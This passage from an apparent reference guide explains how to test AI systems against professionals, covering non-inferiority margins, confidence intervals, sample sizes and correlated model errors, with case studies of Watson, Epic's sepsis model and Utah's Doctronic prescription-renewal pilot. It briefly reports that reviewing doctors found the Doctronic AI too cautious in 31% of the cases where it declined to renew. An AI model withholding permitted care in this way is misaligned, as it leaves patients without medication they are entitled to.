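Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of 50 cases correctly, and an AI system diagnoses 70% of another 50. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 27 points worse for the AI to 7 points better. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes shortfalls that would alarm a hospital. With 500 cases on each side and the same percentages, the interval would run from 15 to 5 points worse for the AI, which is significant. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" can therefore make that result more likely by testing fewer cases.

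A significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would then be. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that unsurprising data can't prove the assumption that the test started from. Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers make the mistake of treating such data as proof.

The Boston study of AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of diagnoses (p = 0.6) or the appropriateness of treatment plans (p = 0.1). But Brodeur and colleagues chose the number of patients mainly by how many the clinic could manage. They also used a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplied each p-value by five because they asked five questions. The correction lowers the risk of reporting a difference that isn't real, but it also makes a finding of "no difference" more likely. If the p-value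 of 0.1 for treatment plans is the corrected one, as seems likely, the uncorrected value was about 0.02, which would normally count as significant.

### How a non-inferiority test works

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the AI is worse than the professionals by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. Let *d* be the AI's error rate minus the professionals', and δ the margin:

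1. The researchers choose δ before they see any results.
2. They run the test and calculate the 95% confidence interval for *d*.
3. They conclude that the AI is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below δ.

An AI that is worse by exactly δ has only a 2.5% chance of passing. With the two-point margin from the contract-drafting claim, the possible results include:

| Interval for the AI's extra serious errors | Conclusion |
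|---|---|
| −3 to −1 points | Better than the lawyers |
| −1.5 to +1.5 points | Non-inferior |
| +0.5 to +1.5 points | Non-inferior, but worse than the lawyers |
| −1 to +3 points | Undecided, although the difference isn't significant |
| +2.5 to +5 points | Worse by more than the margin |

The seemingly contradictory case in the third row also appears in the US drug regulator's guidance. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling two drugs "equivalent". An AI company should likewise publish the interval, because "as good as a lawyer" would mislead customers in the third-row case.

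The Swedish breast screening trial shows how a conclusion can depend on the margin. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept a relative increase of up to 20% in interval cancers, or about one extra cancer per 2,800 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The same data would not have met a 15% margin.

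### Who should choose the margin

The people who would suffer from extra errors, or be held responsible for them, should choose the margin with advice from professionals who know the consequences of each kind of error. For a diagnostic system, that means patients' representatives and clinicians. The seller shouldn't choose it alone, because a wider margin makes the claim easier to prove.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives similar advice for drug trials. It recommends consulting experts or patient representatives on the margin, especially when evidence is sparse. It strongly discourages setting the margin after the results are in, and it rejects choosing a margin just because an affordable trial could meet it. Researchers who can't afford a larger trial should admit that they can't show non-inferiority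 to the expected standard.

AI testers sometimes set the margin by what they can measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because that is about the smallest difference 2,000 test items can show. It states this openly and advises users to choose a smaller margin if an error would be much worse for them than a review. A hospital shouldn't adopt the same margin without considering what a two-point difference would mean for its patients.

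When the costs and benefits are both in money, we can calculate an upper limit for the margin. If an AI draft saves a client $300 and a serious error costs her $20,000 on average, an increase of 300 / 20,000, or 1.5 percentage points, in the rate of serious errors cancels the saving. A two-point margin would then be too wide. Health and convenience are harder to weigh against each other. EMA doesn't let researchers widen a margin because of advantages they only assume, while FDA may accept a wider one if the drug has shown an important advantage.

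The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of using a professional. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a heart attack drug that was tested against an older one, streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase reduced mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. For AI, testers can measure the benefit of a professional by giving the same task to untrained people. If doctors get 80% of cases right and members of the public with a search engine get 70%, a margin of more than 10 points could allow the public's performance to count as professional level.

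Careless testing makes a false pass more likely. If graders miss half of all serious errors, a true gap of 3 points will measure as 1.5, which is inside a 2-point margin. One safeguard is to mix in work from people known to be less skilled and check that it fails. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborns, uses simulated data in a similar way, to check whether each candidate test passes experts and fails non-experts.

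### A 50% score on 220 tasks

For a score of *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about *h* on either side:

*h* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The formula uses 1.96 because the middle 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its average. GDPval's public set has 220 tasks. For a score of 50% on that many tasks, *h* is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220), or 6.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. Halving *h* takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks.

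Using GDPval's 1,980 verdicts as *n* would give a misleadingly small margin of error of 2.2 points, because the verdicts cover only 220 tasks. The uncertainty is much greater for a single occupation. If a model wins on three of the five tasks for lawyers, the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 15% to 95%.

These intervals matter to someone who wants to know how the system would perform on other tasks of the same kind. The US standards agency NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. A buyer needs to know the generalized accuracy, because they will use the system on tasks outside the 220 in the test.

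### No safety stops in 100 consultations

In the AMIE study, supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. If the true rate of stops is *r*, the chance of *n* conversations without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper limit for *r* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

For 100 conversations without a stop, the upper limit on the rate of stops is about 3%. A clinic with 1,000 such conversations a week could therefore need up to about 30 stops a week. The true rate may be far below this limit, but 100 conversations are too few to show that. Researchers would need about 30,000 conversations without a stop to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

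Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for harms not seen in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it applies to subgroups too. About 38 of the AMIE patients were known to be 50 or older, so the limit for that group is nearly 8%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harms. A supervisor watching a chat can see a patient become distressed, but may not notice a wrong reassurance that does harm a month later.

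### A failure rate that rises by no more than half a point

Now suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, and a clinic will accept an AI system only if it raises this by less than half a percentage point. The number of patients needed in each arm (the group with AI and the group without it) is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (δ + *p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected failure rates without and with AI.
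- δ is the margin, here 0.005.
- *z*₁ is 1.96, for a one-sided test with a 2.5% risk of a false pass.
- *z*₂ is 0.84, for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of passing if the expected rates are right.

If both rates are 2%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0392 / 0.000025, or about 12,300 patients per arm. A margin of one percentage point would need a quarter as many.

The answer also depends heavily on how good the AI really is:

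| True failure rate with AI | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | about 6,000 |
| 2.0% | about 12,300 |
| 2.2% | about 35,900 |

Even the system in the last row meets the clinic's standard, but it is so close to the margin that proving this takes almost three times as many patients.

The contract-drafting claim needs a smaller test. With a serious error rate of 6% and a margin of two points, the formula gives about 2,200 drafts from each side. Few sellers will pay lawyers for that many, so they may have to accept a narrower claim.

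### When researchers randomise clinicians

If researchers randomise clinicians rather than patients, they have to multiply *n* by the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one clinician's patients. With 90 patients per clinician and an assumed ρ of 0.005, *D* is 1 + 89 × 0.005, or 1.445. The trial now needs about 45% more patients, or 17,800 per arm, treated by nearly 200 clinicians per arm.

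Recruiting more clinicians works better than adding patients to the same clinicians, which soon stops helping. One clinician's patients, however many, can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent patients, which is 200 in this example.

Tests with human readers have the same problem. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) therefore planned the number of readers as well as cases. It calculated that four people would each have to read 160 cases to show that a model's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of theirs.

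### The Kenyan trial's interval

The Kenyan trial's adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. If 2.0% of patients fail treatment without AI, those limits correspond to failure rates of 1.1% and 2.2% with it. The result is compatible with AI nearly halving failures, having no effect, or slightly increasing them.

A half-point increase would be an odds ratio of about 1.26, so the upper end of the interval would have fallen below that margin. But the trial was designed to show a benefit and had no such margin set in advance, so its result can't support a claim of non-inferiority. Whether the interval stays within the margin also depends on the analysis. A rough calculation from the raw counts, even before allowing for the design effect, gives an interval from 0.4 points lower with AI to 0.7 points higher, which exceeds the half-point margin.

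The trial provides much less information about severe events. For death or hospitalisation, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, which runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that reliably showing small differences in patients' outcomes could take more than 100,000 participants (ICT&health, *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice*, 2026). For example, a trial would need about 73,000 patients per arm to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, before allowing for the design effect.

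### Rare and severe errors

An overall error rate counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose as one error each. To avoid this, testers can multiply the rate of each kind of error by the harm it does and add up the results. In this invented example, a serious error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one:

| Per 1,000 cases | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
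| Professionals | 60 | 2 | 62 | 260 |
| AI system | 20 | 5 | 25 | 520 |

The AI makes fewer than half as many errors but does twice the harm. The weight of 100 is a judgement, so the people who choose the margin should also choose the weight, and testers should publish the separate counts for readers who disagree. The Swedish trial similarly reported dangerous types of interval cancer separately, such as the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other.

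Serious errors are rare, so measuring them takes a very large sample. To show that a rate of 0.2% rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points, a trial would need about 31,000 cases per arm. Testing the system on cases where a mistake would be dangerous needs far fewer. If such cases make up 1% of the work and the system handles 300 of them without a serious error, its serious error rate is probably below 1% on those cases, or 1 in 10,000 across all its work. A random sample would need 30,000 cases to show this. But the method works only if testers can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, and it misses serious errors in cases that look routine.

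### Why one model's mistakes are less independent

If 1,000 clients ask 1,000 different lawyers about the same obscure tax rule, and each lawyer independently has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, about 50 clients will get bad advice. If all the clients instead ask one AI model that has a 5% chance of having learned the rule wrongly, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but a regulator or insurer would see the two risks very differently.

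Real models are less uniform than this, because their answers vary with the wording of a question. Lawyers aren't fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks. One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer may be able to correct it for everyone at once. Testers should use many different kinds of case, because 1,000 versions of one problem may reveal little more than one version.

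Having a second model check the first helps less when the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. If each model is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *c*, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 5%, both are wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 2.6% of the time if *c* is 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

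*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. Comparing only wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, removes part of this problem, but some wrong answers may tempt people as well as models. A fairer baseline would be how often two professionals make the same mistake on the same questions.

### Average, minimum and best

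Professionals also differ from one another. Suppose ten lawyers make serious errors in 2%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 15% of their drafts. Their average is 6%, but a system that matches it does worse than six of the ten, because one careless lawyer pulls the average up. The seller could make three quite different claims:

| Claim | Highest error rate allowed, before any margin | What the tester needs |
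|---|---|---|
| As good as the average lawyer | 6% | A random sample of lawyers |
| Minimally competent | Whatever the profession tolerates, say 10% | An agreed standard |
| As good as the best lawyer | 2% | Lawyers with outstanding records |

For the first claim, the number of lawyers matters as well as the number of drafts. The ten error rates have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The average would be uncertain by about 5 points either way with two lawyers (1.96 × 3.7/√2), even if each wrote thousands of drafts, and by about 1 point with 50.

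*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* found ChatGPT non-inferior to two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding in the brain. That supports a claim about those two specialists, not specialists in general. The result also depended partly on the scale, because the doctors chose from four risk categories while the model gave finer probabilities. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase of care.

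An average may also combine several professions. In the AMIE study, 62 of the 100 patients had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. Matching that group's average score is a reasonable benchmark for this clinic, but it doesn't show that AMIE performs as well as an experienced physician.

A claim of minimal competence needs no human comparison group if the profession has a suitable standard, because the tester can check whether the AI's whole interval meets it. For a claim that the AI matches the best professionals, the tester should choose those professionals from their earlier records, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their champion debaters. Choosing them by their results on the test itself can mistake luck for skill. If 50 equally good lawyers each write 100 drafts and have a true error rate of 6%, the luckiest will probably make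 only one or two errors, despite being no better than the others.

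## Deciding what use the evidence supports

Even a large test against well-chosen professionals supports only uses like the one tested. A system whose contract drafts are good enough for a lawyer to correct may be unsafe for clients to use directly, because the lawyer catches mistakes that clients would miss. How much evidence a use needs therefore depends mainly on who could catch an error before it does harm.

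### Matching evidence to use

The table below is this reference's own proposal, not an official standard. It covers work in which an error can seriously hurt someone. A claim about an AI logo designer needs much less evidence, because a customer can reject a bad logo.

| Use | Who could catch an error | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting under review | A qualified person who checks every draft | A blinded comparison on the buyer's own past work, with a count of serious errors, and a test of how many errors the reviewers catch |
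| Second opinion | A professional who has already formed a view | A randomised comparison of professionals with and without the system, on consecutive cases with known answers |
| First contact with the public | A professional, if the user ever reaches one | A randomised test with ordinary users, scored on what they conclude, then a supervised run with real clients |
| Autonomous use | Probably nobody until the harm appears | A field trial against what people would otherwise get, with a margin chosen in advance, a limit on severe harm, and monitoring after release |

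A licensing exam appears in no row, because passing one shows only that a system is worth testing further.

**Drafting under review.** If a share *e* of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, then *e*(1 − *c*) of the drafts reach the client with a serious error. With *e* at 6% and *c* at 80%, that is 1.2%. But *c* may fall as reviewers learn to trust the system. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter relays the legal scholar Michelle Mello's question of whether it is fair to hold a doctor responsible for an AI's mistake when the AI was right the last 20 times. To measure *c*, a firm can plant known errors in some drafts, preferably after reviewers have used the system for a few weeks, and then remove any they miss.

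In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026). An exam can test how well informed a system is, but a second opinion is useful only if someone makes a better decision after hearing it. A test for this use should therefore also count how often people abandon a correct decision after hearing the system's opinion.

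Professionals should record their own view before seeing the AI's, which may also protect them legally. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study of mock malpractice cases. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

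A system that is the public's first point of contact needs tests with real users, because they may leave out an important symptom or fact. A system used autonomously needs a field trial, because nobody is there to ask the questions it missed.

### How official proposals sort uses

Utah's draft law of November 2026 sorts clinical AI in a similar way, into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider's review, under an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which could not waive malpractice liability.

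The draft's definition of meaningful review is its most useful part. A provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, lets the output go ahead unless someone objects, or is done by someone with too many outputs or too little time. The first row of the table needs a definition this strict because many arrangements with "a human in the loop" would fail it.

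ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for American states, also separates supervised from fully autonomous AI. A bill in the Iowa Legislature defines "advisory AI" as a system that informs either a health care provider or a user, who then decides what to do. The table lists these two uses separately because a doctor can apply clinical judgement to the advice, while a member of the public usually can't.

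These classes don't settle how much evidence a system needs. Utah set thresholds in its agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. However, two doctors may not agree with each other that often. It would be better to base the pass mark on how often two doctors agree when neither sees the other's answer or the AI's.

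Utah is also considering a model based on medical training. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* describes training that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates, followed by a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, mentions an August 2026 paper in which the FDA discussed assessing generative AI devices much as the medical profession assesses physicians. A residency would add the supervised practice that exams leave out, but an AI system, unlike a human resident, can be replaced by a new version halfway through. The framework that the American Medical Association (AMA) published the same month keeps doctors central to care, so it seems to leave no room for autonomous use, however strong the evidence.

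### Watson for Oncology and Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have bought systems on much weaker evidence than the table requires. IBM trained Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For each patient, it sorted treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. The evidence for it was mostly agreement with doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, and found that the two agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancers.

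The study counted a match even if Watson had listed the panel's choice only as "for consideration". The panel also did a second, blinded review of the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. This was reasonable because treatments had changed after some of the original decisions, but reviewing the disagreements alone can only raise the agreement rate. The panel should also have reviewed some of the matches.

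Agreement was much lower at a Danish hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2017 that the hospital had dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. STAT also reported that IBM had published no research on how the system affected doctors or patients. In 2018 it reported on internal documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training on a small number of invented cases.

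A hospital that bought Watson because it had few cancer specialists needed evidence that patients did better with Watson, which an agreement rate could not provide.

The evidence for Epic's sepsis model looked more rigorous. Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, built the model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

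Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an area under the curve of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested:

- The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis.
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).
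- Among the cases it caught were 183 patients whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could most obviously have helped, and there was one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. That is reasonable as a point about the number of alerts, which a hospital can change by choosing a different threshold. But the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, so only a change to the model itself could have raised the 0.63.

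A hospital can run the same kind of check by letting a model score its own patients for a few months without showing anyone the results. This check will matter more from December 28, 2026, when a federal rule will stop requiring certified record systems to disclose how predictive tools work and perform, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### The dispute in JAMA

Watson and Epic's model were meant to help clinicians. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI will soon do better without clinicians. Drawing on research published since January 2024, they say generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines,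 and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. Owens reports that they think superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

Their most controversial argument is that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor makes the care worse. Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The doctor overrules a share *r* of its wrong answers, correcting each one, and a share *w* of its right answers, spoiling each one. Then:

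error rate of the doctor and AI together = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

A doctor who reviews the AI's answers improves accuracy only if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *r* is the share of its errors the doctor corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers the doctor changes to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor corrects half of those errors, the doctor can spoil up to about 5.6% of the right answers before the review lowers accuracy. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases and the doctor still corrects half, the limit is about 1%. A doctor who improved the results of an older model could therefore worsen those of a more accurate one.

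But nobody has measured *r* and *w* for doctors working with a current model and real patients. The trials that compared AI alone with doctors using it had mixed results, and they used cases that a doctor had already written up. The formula also doesn't account for how serious each error is.

Wachter, who answered in the essay "On Straw Men and Doormen", disagrees about where medicine is heading. The *JAMA* article cites his book, *A Giant Leap*, which predicts that doctors with AI will provide the best care, while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". John Whyte, the head of the AMA, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to treat them with a language model.

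Whyte is right that five tasks don't make up a doctor's whole job, but the *JAMA* article makes claims about only those five. The question about chest pain relies on patients' preferences, which matter but don't show which care is safer.

Critics also object that much of the evidence is simulated, and this is the stronger objection. According to Medical Economics, the studies cited include AMIE's simulated consultations, a test of o3 on complex cases and Microsoft's diagnostic system. The objection applies to some of the five tasks more than others:

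| Task | Main evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Text chats with actors, and with 100 supervised patients in Boston | Conversations with no doctor watching |
| Listing possible diagnoses | Published cases, hospital records and the Boston patients | How often healthy people get a false alarm |
| Choosing tests | A simulation that returns findings on request | Whether the tests chosen help real patients |
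| Prescribing treatment | Mostly experts' ratings of written plans | Whether patients recover better when AI decides alone |
| Managing chronic disease | Simulated care over several visits | Months or years of real follow-up |

The evidence is good enough to justify field trials for the first two tasks, but it is weak for chronic disease, where mistakes may take years to appear. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution based on medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult supports that caution, because experts rated the treatment plans more highly but patients didn't clearly do better.

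The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Neal Khosla runs an AI primary care company and that Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with health care holdings. Those interests are a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong. The physician Prasad considers the argument's central claim entirely possible.

In September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler returned to the subject in a STAT opinion piece titled, as given by Emanuel (2026), *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. The title makes a narrower claim than "the best medical care". Emanuel also told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a larger role for AI delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it, which is a fair reply to people who won't discuss autonomous care at all. According to epocrates, payment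 and liability rules still assume a clinician is involved. A forecast for 2030 can justify preparing changes to those rules and running trials now, but a clinic needs evidence about the system it would use today.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places towards letting AI act alone. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026, and its main evidence is a study of 500 urgent care visits. Besides the 99.2% match on treatment plans, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reports that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. When the two differed, expert reviewers judged that the AI performed better 36.1% of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

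The main question in a renewal is whether anything has changed since a doctor prescribed the drug, and the study didn't test how well the AI finds that out. The agreement describes the following procedure:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.
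4. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement also reduces supervision in stages. Doctors review renewals before the prescription goes out for the first 250 patients, and after it goes out for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes these limits as applying to each group of medicines, which may explain why doctors were still checking every renewal in the summer.

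Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it didn't recommend renewal.

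The 97% has the same weakness as Watson's 93%, because the second doctor saw only the disagreements. To raise agreement from the first doctors' 91% to 97%, this doctor must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. If the first doctors' objections had been random, the second doctor should have sided with the AI about 91% of the time too, which would have raised the total to about 99%. So some of the objections were probably about real problems. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the decisions from what the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about.

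From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests, according to Nonalgorithmic. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if someone had followed up every patient, 600 renewals without serious harm would show only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 1 in 200.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compares the pilot with ordinary practice, where covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review. It concedes, however, that a full medical record is most useful for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. It recommends encouraging patients to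 share their records but not requiring them to.

The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and screening patients for signs of bleeding before renewing blood thinners. It reports that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals, so that a patient harmed by a bad renewal would have someone to sue.

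Doctors' groups objected to how the pilot began as well as to the risks. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement late. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five people overseeing the programme in July was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board. It has also started an independent evaluation, which is important because nearly all the results so far come from the company.

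The published results therefore support renewals with a doctor's review, but not autonomous renewals. Under the draft law's definition, later stages of the pilot would be autonomous, because checking renewals afterward or checking only a sample doesn't count as meaningful review. Before those stages begin, Utah should compare patients who use Doctronic with similar patients who renew in the usual way. Hospital visits, laboratory results and whether people keep taking their medicine would be much better evidence than agreement rates.

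Utah is already expanding its health care AI pilots. In October it signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Mello considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk, but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that a narrow permission can quickly grow into a much larger one.

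### Retesting after a model changes

A field trial can take a year or more to run and publish, so the clinical trials published in 2026 mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. Such results are often too pessimistic about current AI, as the slowdown that METR measured among programmers in early 2025 shows.

The argument works best when an old model failed because it lacked knowledge. It is weaker when people caused the failure. A newer model won't help a patient much if the clinician ignores its advice, although it may be better at prompting users for symptoms they left out. Updates can also make a system worse at a particular task. In the tests of free ChatGPT's default models, for example, false legal citations became more common between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A trial of an old model therefore can't establish whether a new one is fit for use.

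Repeating a field trial for every update would be impractical, but a buyer can match the retest to the change:

| What changed | Least retest |
|---|---|
| Prompt or document template | Stored cases with known answers, including past failures |
| Model version | Stored cases, a fresh blinded comparison, and a return to full review for the first few hundred outputs |
| Task, type of client or level of supervision | The same evidence as for a new system |

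Giving both versions the same stored cases makes a retest more precise. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the new one fixes 35 of those errors but makes 20 new ones, leaving 45. The error rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either way. With a different set of 1,000 cases for each version, the interval would be about 2 points either way. Testers should read each of the 20 new errors, since one of them could recommend a fatal dose.

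A medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This suits a company that controls its own model better than one that rents a model its supplier may replace. Without a record of which version of a tool a hospital is running, nobody can tell which test results apply. Utah's draft law would also require hospitals to keep that record for each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic.

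Staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests miss. The system first runs alongside the people doing the work without affecting it, then acts only after their review, and finally acts alone while they check a sample of its work. The operator should decide beforehand which results would justify moving the system back a stage.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 renewals is dangerous and a service handles 1,000 a month, checking 10% of them has a 9.5% chance of finding a dangerous one in a given month, and finding the first would take more than ten months on average. Monitoring should therefore also use pharmacists' warnings, complaints and hospital admissions, which can reveal harm in cases outside the sample.

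### The cost of waiting

All this testing takes time, and in the meantime people without a doctor may run out of medication, such as blood pressure pills, that an AI system could have renewed. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. According to preliminary figures from the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review, the number of primary care physicians per 10,000 people fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024.

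Doctronic and the state cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. An AI renewal service couldn't prevent all of those deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem.

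The right comparator is a mixture of what the system's users would otherwise have done. Let *q* be the share who would have seen a professional. The AI reduces harm overall if:

harm with AI < *q* × harm with a professional + (1 − *q*) × harm with no care

For example, suppose that serious harm follows 2 in 10,000 renewals by a doctor, 6 in 10,000 by AI and 20 in 10,000 missed renewals. The AI does three times as much harm as a doctor, but it reduces harm overall if fewer than about 78% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. If more would have, perhaps because the service mainly attracts busy people who already have a doctor, it does more harm than good. The real values for Utah are unknown, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum that it doesn't know what kind of patients choose the service. The people running a pilot can start to find out by asking each user what they would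 have done without it.

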